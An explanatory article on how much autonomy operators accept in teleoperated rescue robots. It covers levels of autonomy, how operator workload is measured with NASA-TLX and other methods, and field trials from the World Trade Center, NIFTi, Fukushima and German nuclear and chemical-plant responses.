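# How much autonomy operators accept in teleoperated rescue robots, and how the balance is set

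## Rescue robots, their operators and the degrees of autonomy

A rescue robot is a mobile machine that enters places too dangerous or too narrow for people, such as a collapsed building, a burning factory or a damaged nuclear plant, and sends back pictures and measurements or does simple work there. A person at a safe distance usually drives it by giving every movement command over a radio or cable link, which is called teleoperation. This takes a lot of mental effort, known as operator load, and software can take over parts of the job, from stopping short of a hole to planning a whole route. Crews do not always want this help. An operator who is responsible for the robot may prefer to stay in control despite the effort, and so may let the robot do less by itself than it can.

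The main reason to send a robot in first is to save time. After a collapse, precautions and checks can delay rescuers' search for survivors by several hours, according to *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, a University of Nottingham thesis. A remote-controlled robot can begin the search while rescuers wait somewhere safe.

### The robot, the control station and the link

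Most professional ground robots in rescue work come from bomb disposal, as Schneider and Wildermuth noted in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2016). They look much alike, with a battery-powered chassis on tracks and an arm on top. They are rather slow, and operators need a good deal of training to drive them up a staircase. Many also have flippers, small movable tracks that lift and support the robot on stairs and rubble. The research robot in Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues' *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* (2016) is fairly typical, with two main tracks, four flippers that turn independently, a rotating laser scanner, a motion sensor and an arm. Its driver has to control six settings at once (speed, heading and the angle of each flipper), in addition to the arm and the cameras.

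Legged robots are joining tracked ones. At the final of a national rescue robot competition in Guangzhou in October 2026, four-legged robots carried heavy loads over muddy, debris-strewn courses, and robot dogs located trapped people through thick smoke, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026). Legged robots need some automation even when a person does all the steering, because nobody could place each leg by hand in real time. Software keeps the robot balanced and moves its feet.

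Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) trained as operators in a five-day exercise and then described the equipment of KHG, the emergency organisation of the German nuclear industry, in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*. The main robot, a Telemax, has flippers, wheels, four cameras and an arm with six joints. Its control unit has a touchscreen for switching between driving modes, camera views and arm control, and a 10-inch display for the video. The operator sits in a truck with filtered air, parked at a safe distance, and sees the robot's surroundings only through those cameras. A second, smaller robot with its own operator therefore follows the first and films it from outside. Its pictures help with situation awareness, the operator's understanding of where the robot is, what surrounds it and what will happen next.

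Teleoperation depends on the communication link between operator and robot. Schneider and Wildermuth write that this link must carry traffic in both directions with little delay, be secure against interference, and normally have enough capacity for live video. Concrete, metal structures and radiation degrade radio communication. A cable avoids that problem, but it can snag on debris or on the robot, and somebody has to manage the spool. KHG extends its radio range with a relay station on a heavy tracked robot indoors and a 34-metre telescopic mast outdoors.

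Rescue robots search voids that people and dogs cannot reach, map the interior, measure gas or radiation, and inspect damaged structures to see whether rescuers can safely enter. They can also carry a two-way audio link so that a responder can talk to a casualty and make a basic diagnosis. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, a survey of the field, points to many deployments in which robots with partial autonomy or none gave rescuers a better understanding of the site. Some jobs also require a robot arm. In the KHG exercise, an operator had to open a door with a wire loop, extend the flippers to climb a steep ramp at the sill, find an object the size of an AA battery and put it in a shielded container. Three trainees ran this mission, taking about 65 minutes on average.

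### Why a person stays in charge

Crews teleoperated every robot at the World Trade Center in September 2001. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, attributed this to the unexpected complexity of the site, the limits of the sensors and the question of user acceptance. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, found teleoperation still predominant and offered a similar explanation.

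The terrain is part of the difficulty. A partly collapsed building has no reliable floor plan, and rubble can shift under the robot's tracks. Sensors also fail in disaster conditions. Water reflects laser beams away and smoke blocks them, which leaves gaps in the robot's terrain data.

Crews do not want to delegate some judgements. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin give the example of deciding, on incomplete information, whether a victim is dead or alive. If a robot mistakes a living person for debris and moves on, the mistake may not be discovered in time. Talking to a trapped person is also a human job, as is deciding whether what the robot might find justifies a risky move.

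At KHG, one person, the head of operation, is responsible for the plan and for the safety of the crew and equipment, and can intervene while a robot is working. It is hard to take responsibility for a route when nobody in the truck can see why the software chose it. Partly for this reason, industries where errors have severe consequences tend to be conservative. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, for example, some robots there had autonomous capabilities, but operators drove them entirely by hand because they did not trust the automation, according to Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin.

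The Fukushima case helps separate operators' reluctance from technical limits such as bad ground and weak sensors, because autonomous functions were available there but went unused. Better engineering alone may therefore not end the reliance on manual driving. KHG's equipment had no autonomous functions in 2022, so its operators had none to refuse, though Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues found first responders very cautious about adopting any that lacked a thorough evaluation. People who use robots all the time also have reservations. Inna Kovtun, who heads the robotics and drone team of Kyiv's State Emergency Service, told UNITED24 Media for *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* (2026) that robots are a support tool and will never be able to replace people.

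### Five ways to cross a corridor

The level of autonomy is how much the robot decides and does by itself, for a given function at a given time. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys how remotely driven robots and their operators judge terrain. It distinguishes four modes, from direct teleoperation to supervised autonomy. Full autonomy, in which no operator takes part, lies beyond these four.

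One example illustrates all five degrees of autonomy. A tracked robot with four flippers stands at the end of a corridor in a partly collapsed building. Broken brick covers the floor. Halfway along, a fallen door lies tilted on the rubble, with a hole in the floor to its right. Rescuers think someone is trapped in the room at the far end.

**Direct teleoperation.** The operator watches the video and gives every command, such as to drive forward, turn slightly left or raise the front flippers, and the robot carries it out. Software may display a warning over a hole to the robot's right, but it doesn't change the commands. If the operator misjudges the distance and keeps steering right, the robot drives into the hole.

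**Safeguarded teleoperation.** The operator drives as before, but the robot checks each command against its own sensors and blocks or slows the dangerous ones. It stops at the edge of the hole but does not look for a way round, because this kind of safeguard neither infers where the operator wants to go nor plans a new path. The weakness is that if the software classes the fallen door as an obstacle, it stops the robot from climbing it even when the operator can see that the door would hold. Feng and colleagues point out that whether the operator can override the block depends on the design.

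Under **shared control**, the operator and the robot shape the same movement at the same time. For example, the operator pushes the stick straight ahead and the robot bends the path to the left, past the hole. The operator no longer has to steer precisely, but the robot no longer moves exactly as commanded. If the robot's planned path through the door differs from the operator's, the robot may pull away from a sensible route. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin count safeguarding as a form of shared control, but it is useful to separate the two because a robot under shared control can add movement of its own, while a safeguard can only block the operator's.

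Under **supervised autonomy**, the operator marks the far doorway on a map. The robot plans a route, drives it and sets its own flippers, while the operator watches and steps in if something looks wrong. The operator can attend to something else for a while, so the robot's neglect tolerance, which is how long it stays useful without attention, becomes an important property of the system. The operator now has to notice in time that the robot is about to drive over the door, rather than decide whether to drive over it.

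Under **full autonomy**, the crew sends the robot in with an instruction to search the floor. The robot chooses to enter the corridor, crosses it, decides whether the shape in the far room is a person, and reports. In 2016, Schneider and Wildermuth knew of only experimental robots that could search an area and mark what they found. They described the robots in actual rescue use as teleoperated or semi-autonomous.

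Feng and colleagues treat their modes as points on a continuum, and real systems often mix them. A robot can also change its level of autonomy during a mission, which is called variable autonomy. For example, the operator might drive by hand through brick rubble, then hand control to the robot once the floor is clear.

### Autonomy function by function

The five degrees are convenient labels, but each describes the robot as a whole. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a human-machine system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to a different extent. The paper uses a ten-step scale for the automation of decisions. At step 1 the computer offers no assistance. At step 5 it carries out its own suggestion if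 the human approves, at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, and at step 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

The split matters because two robots that automate different functions could both fairly be called semi-autonomous. In the corridor, for example, software might do the sensing and analysing for robot A but only the acting for robot B.

| Function | Robot A | Robot B |
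|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The robot scans the corridor and builds a map | The operator aims the camera |
| Analysing | Software marks the hole and the loose brick | The operator judges the ground from the video |
| Deciding | The operator picks the way past the hole | The operator draws a path on the video image |
| Acting | The operator drives the tracks and flippers | The robot follows the path and sets its flippers |

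The same label would cover both robots, but their operators do different work. Robot A's operator gets a good picture of the surroundings and has to steer by hand. Robot B steers itself, but its operator must spot the hole alone, through a narrow camera view. If a marking on robot A's map is wrong, the operator can ignore it. If robot B slips off the path beside the hole, it is already moving when the operator finds out.

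Risk also depends on which functions are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were more willing to accept high automation in gathering and analysing information than in decisions where an error could have serious consequences, because people who no longer make a decision tend to lose track of the situation and stop checking the machine. In a rescue, this suggests automating mapping before decisions about victims. The level of automation can also be set separately for each sub-task, so a robot can control its flippers entirely by itself while a person does all the steering.

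### Accepted autonomy

Petr Zuzánek, Karel Zimmermann and Václav Hlaváč named this compromise in "Accepted Autonomy for Search and Rescue Robotics", which the bibliography site Researchr lists in the proceedings of MESAS 2014, a meeting on modelling and simulation for autonomous systems. They argue that controlling every joint manually overloads an operator who should be concentrating on the mission, and that a fully autonomous robot needs little attention but gives operators less control than they will accept. Accepted autonomy is therefore the amount of independent action, between these extremes, that a robot's operator is willing to use in practice.

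The idea grew out of Zimmermann and Hlaváč's practical work in a European team that built semi-autonomous robots with fire services. In that team's report, *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues argue that a robot's autonomy is useless if the people in the team do not accept it, and that the operator must be able to follow what the robot is doing and why. Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues later turned the compromise into a design. The operator controls speed and heading, while the software sets the flippers and returns control of them to the operator when it finds no safe position.

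They write that more autonomy is needed to cut the operator's load, but that it "still has to fall within the bounds accepted by the operators". Acceptance is thus a limit, and the designer reduces the load as far as possible within it. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish what a robot can physically cross from what its operator finds acceptable, and note that operators may reject ground that the robot rates as passable.

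Autonomy reduces the operator's workload but also the operator's control. An operator who keeps full control must set every track and flipper by hand, which leaves little attention for finding victims. Automating as much as possible reduces the workload most, but it takes away decisions for which the crew must answer. An operator who finds that intolerable will switch the automation off and lose the relief it provided.

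Číhala, Pecka and colleagues (2025), in *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control?*, give reasons to doubt that giving up control reliably reduces the operator's workload. In their field experience, automatic flippers could be so unreliable that correcting their errors took the operator nearly as much effort as working the flippers by hand. In simulation, with an outside view of the robot that real operators seldom have, an experienced driver crossed obstacles better by working all six controls at once than by using any of the automated methods. Inexperienced drivers did clearly worse with the same controls than with the other methods. The load that Zuzánek, Zimmermann and Hlaváč set out to relieve thus depends heavily on who is driving, and a level of autonomy that suits a novice may hinder an expert.

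## What driving by hand costs the operator, and how that load is measured

An operator driving a rescue robot by hand has to move it while working out from the video where it is and what lies ahead. Chiou and colleagues felt the strain of both tasks when they trained at KHG, and they concluded that the demands on the operator's attention were the main limit on performance. Perceptual demands came from narrow camera views, changing light and unsteady picture quality, while task demands came from moving the robot and especially its arm. Each kind of demand makes the other worse, because steering takes attention away from the video, and a poor understanding of the video makes steering harder.

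### Where the load comes from

A small robot's camera sits very close to the ground. Some of the robots at the World Trade Center were only 6 centimetres high, and their video gave no sense of depth, so the operator had to guess how steep a slope was or whether the robot would fit under a beam. Murphy lists judging headroom among the major problems there. One model could project a laser grid onto the scene to help with distances, but the grid was hard to interpret. The robots also often rolled over objects or got trapped against obstacles just outside the camera's view.

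Better pictures would not solve every problem with driving by hand. In experiments reported by Vision Systems Design (2011), Keith Jones and colleagues at Texas Tech University asked people to drive a search robot through various kinds of openings. Even untrained operators accurately judged the robot's size against the opening, but they overrated their own skill at guiding it through, though practice improved their judgement.

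Video delay adds to the operator's work. If the video arrives half a second late, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, the top speed of one model used at the World Trade Center, is 25 centimetres further on than it appears to be. The operator must either keep predicting where the robot is or stop after each short move and wait for the picture to catch up. Extra joints also make the robot harder to control. To open the door in the KHG exercise, the operator had to control the arm while reversing the robot to give the door room to swing.

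The operator also has to tell the team what the robot has found, by radio or face to face, while still driving. This takes attention, but it can also help. In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) followed five operators through a disaster drill and found that they turned to teammates when they had trouble understanding what the robot's camera showed. They talked mostly about how the picture related to what they already knew and how to plan the search.

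Most operators are already tired when they start the job. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems that a crew has about 20 minutes to get its robot running if it wants to be invited to the next disaster, and that this pressure, combined with travel, long days and little sleep, causes severe mental fatigue. Tired operators then add to their own workload. The KHG trainees made many unnecessary movements with the robot and its arm as their stress grew, and two of the three needed a spotter near the robot to guide them out.

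### What operators did at the World Trade Center and in drills

The World Trade Center response was researchers' first chance to study robot operators in a real rescue. Casper and Murphy analysed the records and reported 17 findings. Their recommendations included more research on interfaces that support perception. Mark Micire, also on Murphy's team, reviewed the robots' videotapes and counted the events in each run.

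Runs in a void averaged 6 minutes 44 seconds, and the longest lasted 24 minutes 40 seconds. During one 12-hour shift the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting. The load therefore came in short bursts, late in long days. Something blocked the camera for 18% of an average run. For another 8.9% the robot was stuck on top of rubble or in the wrong configuration for the ground. Operators of the smaller robots spent roughly a tenth of their time adjusting the headlights, even though they knew the camera corrected its own brightness and cancelled out the change. They said they were trying anything that might give them a better view.

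They also missed human remains. In one void the camera passed three sets, but the many task force members who watched the footage repeatedly on site recognised only one. Firefighters in Florida later spotted the other two on the tapes. Murphy takes this as a sign that unaided perception, especially when impaired by fatigue, may not be good enough for search work. But fatigue can only partly explain the misses, because the remains were hard for anyone to recognise.

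In later field studies, ground robots inside collapsed buildings were moving only 51% of the time, and just 44% of what operators did related directly to navigation, according to Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues in *Search and Rescue Robotics*. Even a robot that steered perfectly would therefore take over less than half of the operator's activity. The operator would still have to look, interpret and decide where to search, though automatic driving might improve that work by freeing attention for it.

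Operators have limited attention. In drills before 2001, a lone operator could drive straight past a victim in front of the robot, according to *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016) from CRASAR, the rescue robotics centre that fielded the World Trade Center robots. Murphy and colleagues report that performance improved ninefold when two operators worked together. A crew that can spare a second person to watch the screen therefore has a serious alternative to automation.

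### Asking the operator: NASA-TLX

To find out whether automation reduces the load, most researchers start by asking the operator. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* draws on ratings of ten load-related factors from 16 experiments, including flight simulations. The questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. A higher rating means a heavier load on every scale. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating there means the operator thinks the task went badly.

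The full procedure in the manual from NASA has two parts. The operator rates each scale from 0 to 100 by marking a line with 20 equal steps. The operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load of this task. The number of times the operator picks a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The weights always add up to 15, so the score is

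**load = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15**

Suppose an operator has driven by hand through rubble and gives the ratings 80, 20, 70, 50, 60 and 55, with weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1. The products are 400, 0, 280, 100, 180 and 55, which add up to 1,015. Dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives 67.7. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which is known as raw TLX. For the same operator this gives 55.8.

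The gap matters when a crew compares two ways of driving. The last column below adds a hypothetical second mode, in which the control stick pushes against the operator's hand near obstacles.

| Scale | Weight | Manual driving | Stick that pushes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 70 | 55 |
| Performance | 2 | 50 | 55 |
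| Effort | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Frustration | 1 | 55 | 70 |
| **Weighted score** | | **67.7** | **58.7** |
| **Raw TLX** | | **55.8** | **60.0** |

The new stick reduces the load on the weighted TLX score but increases it on raw TLX. It relieves mental demand and time pressure, which this operator considers the main sources of load, but adds physical work, which the operator considers irrelevant. The two scores differ because raw TLX counts all six subscales equally.

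Gaps of this size also occur in real data. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, had seven people complete the full version after a chart-reading task. Their average was 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. Ten others who completed only the short version gave similar ratings and averaged 50. Comparing the first group's weighted score with the second group's raw score would suggest a difference in load that came almost entirely from the weighting. The groups were very small and nobody was driving a robot, but comparing weighted and raw scores across robot experiments can mislead in the same way.

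Neither the raw nor the full version of the NASA-TLX is clearly better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared them, in which the raw version was variously more, less or equally sensitive. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's survey, the full version took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the raw version, and participants rated it as more frustrating to fill in. The most important thing is to use one version throughout a comparison and state which one.

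Both versions share some weaknesses. The operator usually answers after the run, so one score covers both the easy corridor and the bad staircase. It can help to have operators rate the task while watching a recording of it. NASA's manual cites two simulator experiments in which ratings made this way agreed closely with ratings made at the time. This would suit rescue crews, who can record the robot's video anyway. Hart also warns that doing a very different task just before can affect the ratings, which is a reason to vary the order in which operators try the control modes. There is also no agreed "redline", a score above which the load is too high, so a result of 67.7 is useful mainly for comparison with another score from the same experiment.

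Scores on individual scales can change even when the total doesn't, but these changes should be interpreted cautiously. *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of teleoperation over 10,000 kilometres, found a low overall score of 10.7 that stayed steady over time. Only mental demand rose, by about 15% in the second session, so longer use might tire people. But the researchers tested three factors on each of the six scales, and with that many comparisons a single modest result could easily be due to chance.

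### Giving the operator a second task

Researchers can test more directly how much attention driving takes by giving the operator a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that driving left little attention to spare. Researchers can also measure how much the driving suffers when they add the second task.

*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) combined this method with raw TLX. Sixteen people placed objects with a robot arm while doing a monitoring task. They controlled the arm once with a joystick and once in a mode that used their gaze to help direct it. The average load score was 32.54 with the joystick and 18.26 with gaze assistance. The monitoring task also slowed the arm work less, on average, in the gaze-assisted mode. The two measures agree, which makes the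 result more convincing than the questionnaire alone. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in load scores runs from about 4 to 24 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and a result from placing objects with an arm may not hold for driving over rubble.

The method is weak because the extra task adds to the operator's load, and operators can choose which task to neglect. An operator who ignores the light to concentrate on driving will appear to have no spare attention. Nobody would add such a task to a real rescue either. In a drill, though, a trainer can time second tasks that are already part of the job, such as answering the radio or spotting a victim at the side of the picture.

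### Checking what the operator knows

An operator can feel relaxed and be wrong about where the robot is. Researchers check for this with situation-awareness probes. The experimenter pauses the run, hides the screen and asks, for example, which way the robot is facing, what is behind it, and what will happen if it keeps going. The experimenter then compares the answers with the facts. Probes expose false beliefs that load scores miss, but they don't show how hard the operator worked to get the answers right. They also interrupt the work, and at a real collapse site the experimenter may have no way to check the answers.

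Burke, Murphy and colleagues, in *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a way to rate operators' awareness without interrupting them. They film the robot's view and the operator with two to four cameras, and trained raters then classify what the operator says. A remark may, for example, concern the robot's state, its position or the surroundings, or connect a new observation with an earlier one. In a study of 28 operators, those whose awareness was rated high also performed better. Operators who talked more with teammates about the goals of the task had higher awareness ratings and found the victim more often. The study doesn't make clear whether talking improved their awareness or whether people who understood the scene had more to say. The method probably underrates quiet operators who understand the scene well.

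### Signals from the body, and clues from the driving

Sensors can monitor an operator continuously, without the operator having to answer questions. They might show, for instance, that the load rose at the foot of the stairs and fell at the top. But these signals also change for reasons other than load. Heart rate goes up with mental strain, but also with fear, heat and physical effort. Pupils widen when people concentrate, and also when the screen dims because the robot has driven into a dark void.

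Pupil size also varies a great deal between people, so *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload in Users* (2025), a study of people wearing a powered suit on their legs, used the percentage change from each person's own resting pupil size. For example, a pupil that grows from 4.0 to 4.4 millimetres counts as a 10% increase.

Two experiments from 2026 used several physiological signals to measure load. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) recorded blink rate, facial temperature and skin conductance, which rises as an aroused person begins to sweat. The operators also filled in NASA-TLX after each condition. A dashboard displayed the signals live, and such readings could also trigger changes in a robot's autonomy during a run. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*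 (2026) merged the same three signals into a single load index, after rescaling each one to the person's own average and spread. For someone who averages 15 blinks a minute with a spread of 5, a rate of 20 is one unit above normal. This index can be used to compare one operator's load across control modes, but not to compare the loads of two operators, because the rescaling removes the difference between them.

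A headband that shines near-infrared light through the forehead can track blood flow in the front of the brain, which usually increases with mental effort. But according to *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026), activity there can suddenly drop when the demands become extreme, for example because of a very long delay. A low reading may therefore mean either that the operator finds the task easy or that the operator is overwhelmed. How well the operator is driving usually helps to tell the two apart.

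Driving performance can mislead too, since operators may keep up their results for a while by trying harder. Other behavioural measures, such as the number of commands the operator gives or the robot's speed, are easy to collect. *Cognitive and Behavioural Effects of Haptic Feedback for ROV Teleoperation* (2026) had novices steer an underwater vehicle through a cross-current by camera, and used average speed as a sign of confidence alongside NASA-TLX. Speed would be harder to interpret on rubble, because a slow driver may be unsure or just being careful.

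### Why the lowest load is not the best

The control mode with the lowest load score may not be the best one, because the surest way to lower the score is to give the operator nothing to do. An idle operator may lose track of the robot, and this risk grows once the robot mostly drives itself. In the corridor with the fallen door, an operator might rate ten minutes of watching as very easy, look away, and look back to find the robot tilted on the door. Working out how it got there and which way is safe would then take all the attention that the automation had saved.

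Hart notes that long, apparently undemanding monitoring can also produce extremely high load ratings because of boredom. In the studies Hart surveyed, load and situation awareness sometimes rose together, sometimes moved in opposite directions, and sometimes showed no connection. A load score therefore can't replace a check of what the operator knows. If a new mode lowers the NASA-TLX score by ten points but operators answer more probes wrongly or drive past more victims, the crew is searching less effectively despite the lower load.

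## How much autonomy rescue crews use when it is offered

The clearest evidence of how much autonomy operators accept comes from real missions in which crews could choose how to drive, because in most experiments on operator load the researcher chooses the control mode. Researchers have recorded few such missions. In one of the most informative, in December 2011, firefighters sent a robot into a tunnel full of wrecked cars.

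### The NIFTi tunnel trial

NIFTi was a four-year European project that developed rescue robots with the Dortmund fire brigade and Italy's national fire corps. In its first trial, in January 2011, firefighters steered robots entirely by hand around crashed cars in a large garage. They spent about half their time navigating and a third of the rest looking for a way through. Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues (2014), in *Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response*, recall that the local fire chief was asked whether such robots would ever play a role in disaster response. The chief replied, "No ... At least not in my lifetime." The trial confirmed that manual driving added to the operators' load, which was one reason the researchers made the next robot more autonomous.

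By December the ground robot could plan a route and drive it. The tunnel section was 25 metres long and 10 metres wide and contained debris, pallets, barrels, wrecked vehicles and smoke. The firefighters had 40 minutes to assess the scene with this robot and a drone. The mission commander and the robot's operator worked from a remote command post, while the drone's pilot stood near the site.

The operator could name or select a destination and let the robot find its own way there, give short spoken commands such as "go left", or steer by hand. The destination could be an object such as a car, and the software would then pick a spot from which the robot could look inside, as a firefighter would. A person stood in for the speech-recognition software, so software errors in recognising commands cannot explain the results.

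According to Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, every operator began with a high degree of autonomy but took back control about 5 metres into the tunnel, where the path became harder and many more objects came into view. *Usage of Autonomy Features in USAR Human-Robot Teams* (Larochelle, Kruijff and van Diggelen, 2013), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that the firefighters drove three times more by hand than with any level of autonomy, so about three quarters of the driving was manual.

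Both papers give similar reasons: reliability, trust and transparency, which is how easily an operator can tell what the robot is doing and why. The robot was slow, and it often failed to carry out an instruction or stopped partway without adequately explaining the problem. If an operator sends it to a car at the far end of the tunnel and it halts after three metres, it may still be calculating, have judged a gap too narrow, or have lost track of its position. The operator can't tell which from the video, and the quickest way to get the robot moving again is to drive it manually.

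### Dislike of autonomy, or poor autonomy?

Larochelle and colleagues conclude that these factors must improve before operators will delegate control, however capable the robot is. The trial is weak evidence that this holds for capable robots, because no operator in the tunnel had a fast and reliable one. All of the operators tried autonomy first, which suggests they didn't dislike it on principle. They gave up on it during a mission with a time limit, using a slow robot that kept stopping.

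The operators may also have taken over because there was suddenly more to look at. An operator who is steering can stop on noticing something and turn for a better view, while one who sets destinations has to decide beforehand where to look. In the January trial, the firefighters drew maps that placed most objects within a metre of their true position, although the researchers had worried that so much manual driving would leave them with a poor picture of the scene. If operators steer partly to look around, they would give up only some of the driving even with better navigation software.

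The best way to tell whether operators dislike autonomy itself or only poor autonomy would be to give the same operators a better robot. Robinson et al. (2022) come close to this in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, for which they interviewed operators about missions modelled on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US contest in which robots explored underground spaces. The operators described an urge to take over from the robots, and said they had learned to trust them as the software improved over six to twelve months. One admitted that taking over for lack of confidence had caused robots to roll over and had damaged their hardware.

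This suggests that reluctance can fade when the autonomy gets better, and that manual control is not always the safe choice. But these operators had months to watch their robots improve, while a fire crew may first see a new function on a training day.

Operators' habits also affect how much autonomy they are comfortable with. *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024) presents a robot with adjustable levels of autonomy for teams that dismantle drug labs. The operators liked being able to take control, which improved their trust, but they found "autonomy first, teleoperation second" a big step from the way they used robots and felt more comfortable with the reverse.

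Even when the same operators drove a whole mission by hand, software running in the background helped by marking rooms they had missed. At the end of a room, they could also let the robot drive itself to the next unexplored one or back to the start. They seem to have been more willing to hand over routine travel than the search.

Crews can also accept a robot without accepting its autonomy. In summer 2011, the NIFTi project held an exercise in Dortmund in which people drove every robot by hand. Afterwards, the fire chief said that a first deployment had moved into the "foreseeable future". That deployment took place in Mirandola in July 2012, when the project helped Italy's fire corps assess earthquake damage to historical buildings.

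The researchers took only part of their system to Mirandola, concentrating on robust functions: robot control, video and three-dimensional laser mapping. They also mounted a camera on a mast so that the operator could see the robot while steering it through tight spaces. Local rescue workers were sceptical until they saw what information the robots could provide. Both the ground robot's operator and the drone's pilot still suffered from cognitive overload, although the ground operator could relax for a moment between driving and observing.

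### Driving by hand at Fukushima and in a burned chemical plant

The evidence about why operators drove manually at Fukushima is second-hand. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin attribute the manual driving to a lack of trust, relying on an earlier source. Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues also treat Fukushima as a case of autonomy that people did not accept, citing a personal communication from the rescue-robotics researcher Satoshi Tadokoro. These remarks don't establish which functions the operators turned down or why.

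Lack of training may also be part of the explanation. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin mention that plant workers had to operate military-grade robots there after only brief training. Someone who has just learned to steer a robot has had little chance to find out how its automatic functions behave, and trying them out for the first time in a damaged reactor building is risky.

In a more recent mission in Germany, an outsider could easily mistake a technical constraint for reluctance. Two weeks after a fire at a chemical plant in November 2024, responders learned that a damaged reactor contained a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. The task force of Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues sent in a Telemax, the same make of robot that KHG uses, to open a valve so that the plant could feed in an inert gas (*Lessons from the Field*, 2026). Everyone had to stay about 200 metres away.

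The team had to remove the robot's add-on box, which held a laser scanner, thermal cameras, and software to help the operator search and explore. The box needed a Wi-Fi link, which nobody could set up over that distance in the time available, and it had no protection against the corrosive air. Only the manufacturer's radio could reach the robot, through two relay stations on nearby roofs, and it carried little more than basic video and driving commands.

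So the operators drove by hand, extremely cautiously. They took about 10 minutes to cover a short distance, while a member of the plant's crisis team helped them recognise the right reactor on the screen. They then opened the valve with a loop of metal rope on an extension that the plant's locksmith shop had made for the robot's arm.

Lichtenfeld and colleagues think that automatic driving to a chosen point would have been particularly useful, because they already knew where the reactor was. Yet in a tally of manual and automatic driving, this mission would look the same as one in which the crew had refused all help. It is unclear whether the crew would have relied on the software beside the reactor, and the team concedes that research software cannot guarantee fully reliable operation.

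### What nuclear responders ask of a robot

KHG's operators had no autonomous functions available, but the 2022 exercise gives some idea of why such an organisation might do without them. As a warm-up, the trainees drove the Telemax out of a warehouse full of vehicles and machinery, then used its arm to stack six small wooden pieces into a slide and release a steel ball at the top. Poor light, a narrow view and lagging video made even this task stressful. The mission with the door and the mock radioactive object followed.

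Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues talked informally with KHG's staff instead of interviewing them, to avoid interfering with the exercise. They got the impression that reliability mattered most. KHG needs robots that work on request and can run around the clock. It also prefers simple robots that are easy to learn and have few or no extras. Autonomous functions are at a disadvantage because they add something that can fail and that operators must learn. The researchers add that legal and ethical concerns make organisations cautious, as does the chance that something unforeseen will require a human decision.

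The researchers think better pictures alone would not remove the strain that the trainees felt, because somebody would still have to control the robot and its arm. They recommend variable autonomy instead, with functions that an operator can call on when needed. KHG's professional operators told them that organisations like theirs were looking for a careful, gradual introduction of this kind. That is encouraging, but the operators were talking to researchers who work on variable autonomy and may have agreed out of politeness. Operators using these functions in a later exercise would be stronger evidence.

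The wish for dependable, simple equipment extends beyond the nuclear industry. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, by Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues, draws on the opinions of disaster-management experts. It lists robustness, speed, versatility and ease of use as requirements for rescue work that research robots may not meet. A crew can therefore have good reasons to leave a function switched off even if it performs well in the laboratory.

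### What dog handlers already know

Search-dog handlers already work with a partner that acts on its own. Mott and Williams, in *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, interviewed three handlers from volunteer rescue teams in the United States. All three described a constant negotiation over who leads. Good handlers give the dog as much freedom as possible and follow while it works a scent. They step in when the dog doesn't understand something important, such as lightning, a helicopter, other dogs nearby or a change in the team's plan. They also choose where to start the dog by working out how long ago the missing person passed and whether it has rained since.

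Researchers who study robot operators mostly ask how to earn their trust, but these handlers were more worried about the harm that distrust does. One, whom the paper calls Paul, said that when a search fails through a mistake, nine times out of ten it is because the handler did not trust the dog. Another, David, recalled a first mission on which the dog wanted to climb a neighbouring peak. The people running the search insisted the team stay in its assigned area, and David didn't argue. The two lost hikers were on that peak, though they later got home safely by themselves.

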